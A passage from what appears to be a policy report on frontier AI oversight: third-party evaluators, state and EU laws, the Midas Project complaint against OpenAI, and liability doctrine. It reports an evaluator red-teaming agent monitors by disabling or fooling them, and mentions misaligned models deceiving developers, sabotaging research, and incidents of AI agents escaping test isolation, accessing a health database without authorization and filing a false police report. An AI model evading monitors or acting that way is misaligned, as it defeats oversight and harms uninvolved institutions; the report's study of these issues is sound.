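An outside evaluator can object without risking a job at the company, but needs the company's permission to see the evidence. The terms vary by project. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published reviews of both the original report and a revised one, and described how the two versions differed. It also promised to publish again if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinion. METR made a similar arrangement for its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. These terms make it harder for a company to get approval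 for one document and publish another.

Redaction is more difficult, because readers can't judge the importance of something they haven't seen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR could not make the same statement in its November study of Anthropic's pace, which the company had heavily redacted. Readers of both reports at least know that the November study requires more trust.

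A company can therefore veto part of what an evaluator publishes, but the evaluator can't stop a release. METR's power comes from publishing its disagreement, as it did over Anthropic's August report. This can embarrass a company, but usually only after the release decision has been made.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the monitors that check the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR took this as a sign that current models would find the task very hard. An evaluator who saw only a finished report could hardly have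 learned this.

Amodei wants federal law to require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", along with risk assessments, audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic voluntarily committed to such evaluators and has begun working with them. A White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. The three fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

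A company can end an evaluator's access if the arrangement is voluntary, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Legislation could make access harder to withdraw. Companies could also agree in writing now that employees may answer an embedded evaluator's questions without asking permission, which would remove one source of fear.

### What the law requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law even if nobody gets hurt. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic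 risk or their compliance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies above the same revenue level. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The amended act follows California's approach, under which developers are expected to comply with the frameworks they publish. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. The ban would have let a court consider whether a release was too dangerous, but the main question now is whether the developer followed its own framework.

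Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover a breach that no employee or watchdog has reported, though the audits could also become rituals of the kind Power described.

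The European Union's approach is closer to a duty to keep risk acceptable. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and in most cases to use independent evaluators. Breaking the Code is not an offense in itself, but it can be evidence that a company has broken the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

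Under the Code, the company still decides first what risk is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree. It is unclear whether a state regulator can do the same under a law that holds a company only to its own framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's central rule came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards protect against misaligned models, which might deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities.

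OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI also said the Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't establish this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of working alone.

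The wording leaves room for argument. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the description of the risk, but the list of safeguards beside it includes protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" with no such condition. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguard, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. The Midas Project's reading fits the list of requirements better. Under either reading, the safeguard is tied to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the public release date isn't the best test of whether OpenAI complied.

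Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, found nothing ambiguous in the documents and objected that OpenAI had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. His point about updating the plan is the stronger one. OpenAI wrote the framework, knew the question would arise for the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and could have clarified the wording beforehand. Instead, it published its interpretation at the same time as the release that relied on it.

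The complaint has produced no public ruling. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no penalty over the model. Fortune (2026) reported that experts raised the same safeguard again after the Hugging Face attack in July. The attack shows that loss of control during internal use was a real danger at OpenAI within months of the dispute, but it involved other models, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguard.

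California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it tested its models. Its caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws let the state challenge careless conduct and misleading assurances without first working out what an ambiguous framework required.

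### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less or to write less clearly. A company can violate a requirement for "two independent tests by June" by missing the deadline, but it may never clearly violate a requirement for "appropriate testing."

OpenAI's documents offer some support for this. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to address specific legal obligations, including SB 53, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks describe very similar capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework lists specific safeguards for a High cyber capability and requires a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones. In the mitigation section of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety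 mitigations" and says it will not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is therefore less specific on these points than the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own use.

The comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding enforcement. One document had to satisfy several laws, which encourages general language. The law also widened what OpenAI covers. OpenAI's legal framework includes manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological threats, and it counts much smaller disasters as catastrophic. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote months before SB 53 became law, was already ambiguous on the point The Midas Project raised.

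Fines alone seem too small to explain much. In the example, needless safeguards cost $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty for one violation, so a company that cared only about money would omit them even if it were sure to be caught once. Companies may worry more about bad publicity, investor lawsuits, and misleading-statement claims. They can also support stricter rules for selfish reasons. In August, OpenAI proposed expanding California's requirements. Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control company, warned that the cost could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers (Fortune, 2026).

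Vagueness may still be acceptable in exchange for enforcement if the alternative is a precise promise that nobody can enforce. But SB 53 leaves a lot vague, because it lets companies choose most of the content. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The Midas Project objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies both write the standards and grade themselves.

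Contract law offers a partial remedy. Courts often interpret an ambiguous term in a standard contract against the party that wrote it. If regulators read safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI would have gained nothing from unclear wording and would have had a reason to fix it early. Companies could respond by promising less, so legislators would also have to require minimum content, such as a dated passing score and a description of what happens if a model fails.

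### Would meeting a threshold help in court?

Someone harmed by a model could sue its developer for negligence, and would normally have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The company might answer that the model had passed the company's tests and that other developers used similar tests.

US courts have treated such arguments as relevant but not decisive since at least *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have received a weather warning, but few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

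A company's own threshold is weaker evidence than an industry custom, because only one company had to agree to it. Courts often let juries hear about a company's internal rules without treating them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, a case about a customer who slipped on a wet floor, the Indiana Supreme Court explained that this approach encourages companies to follow best practices without turning those practices into legal duties. Companies would write fewer strict internal rules if every one became a duty.

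Hand later proposed a test that fits the calculations in this report closely. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Let *H* be the full harm that safeguards would prevent, so that the net loss *L* equals *H* − *C*. The earlier condition, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), then becomes

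*C* < *pH*.

In the example with $1 billion of harm, safeguards cost $10 million and a model that passes the company's test still has a 3.1% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm is $31 million, which exceeds the cost of the safeguards, so omitting them is negligent under Hand's test even though the model passed the company's. A court would count the harm to everyone, whereas a company that expects to pay for only a fifth of it may have set its threshold based on that share. Few courts do this calculation openly, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the company's own risk estimates to argue that it was negligent.

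OpenAI has already used a version of the custom argument outside court. Its spokesperson said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If every lab has the problem, it may be hard to solve, which matters when deciding whether OpenAI acted reasonably. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still find that the whole industry was careless.

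Passing a threshold would matter even less under strict liability, where the company pays for harm from a defective or unusually dangerous product however careful it was. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT claims both negligence and strict liability, and names OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally. After a biological attack, a plaintiff might find causation hardest to prove. The company would argue that the attacker chose to commit the crime and could have got the same help from another model.

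### Comply or explain

UK company law handles departures another way. Since the 1990s, listed companies have had to either follow a code of corporate governance or explain publicly why they did not. A company may, for example, let one person serve as both chair and chief executive if it gives its reasons. The company bears the burden of justifying the departure, and shareholders who find its reasons poor can sell their shares or vote against the directors.

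The weakness of requiring explanations is that companies can learn which phrases attract no questions. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 UK companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance with the code increased, but that companies often gave standard explanations when they departed from it.

SB 53 applies a similar rule to amendments. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if it departs from the framework without changing it, it breaks the law, so a company that foresees a conflict has a strong incentive to rewrite the framework first.

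A company that departs from a threshold should explain why at the time. It could name the threshold, the evidence, the person who decided and the result that would make it reverse the decision. This would be a public version of the reason codes that lenders record when they override a credit score. For biological risks, the company might have to share dangerous details only with a regulator. The larger problem is that shareholders who dislike an explanation can act on it, but the people most at risk from a model may own no shares, buy nothing from the company and have no right to an answer.

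### People who had no part in the decision

The Hugging Face attack is a mild example of an outside company bearing the burden. According to California's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. In August, a group of state attorneys general objected that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General (2026)).

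Incidents involving AI agents also affected institutions other than Hugging Face. Several advocacy groups sued five AI companies on November 12, and their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these institutions had agreed to take part in a test. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

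Courts can make a company pay for harm of this size, but they are much less able to do so after a catastrophe. The advocacy groups cite Anthropic's November filing to investors, in which the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Suppose an attack carried out with a model's help killed people and caused $1 trillion in losses, and a court found the developer fully responsible. If the company and its insurers could raise $200 billion, the victims, their families and taxpayers would bear the other $800 billion.
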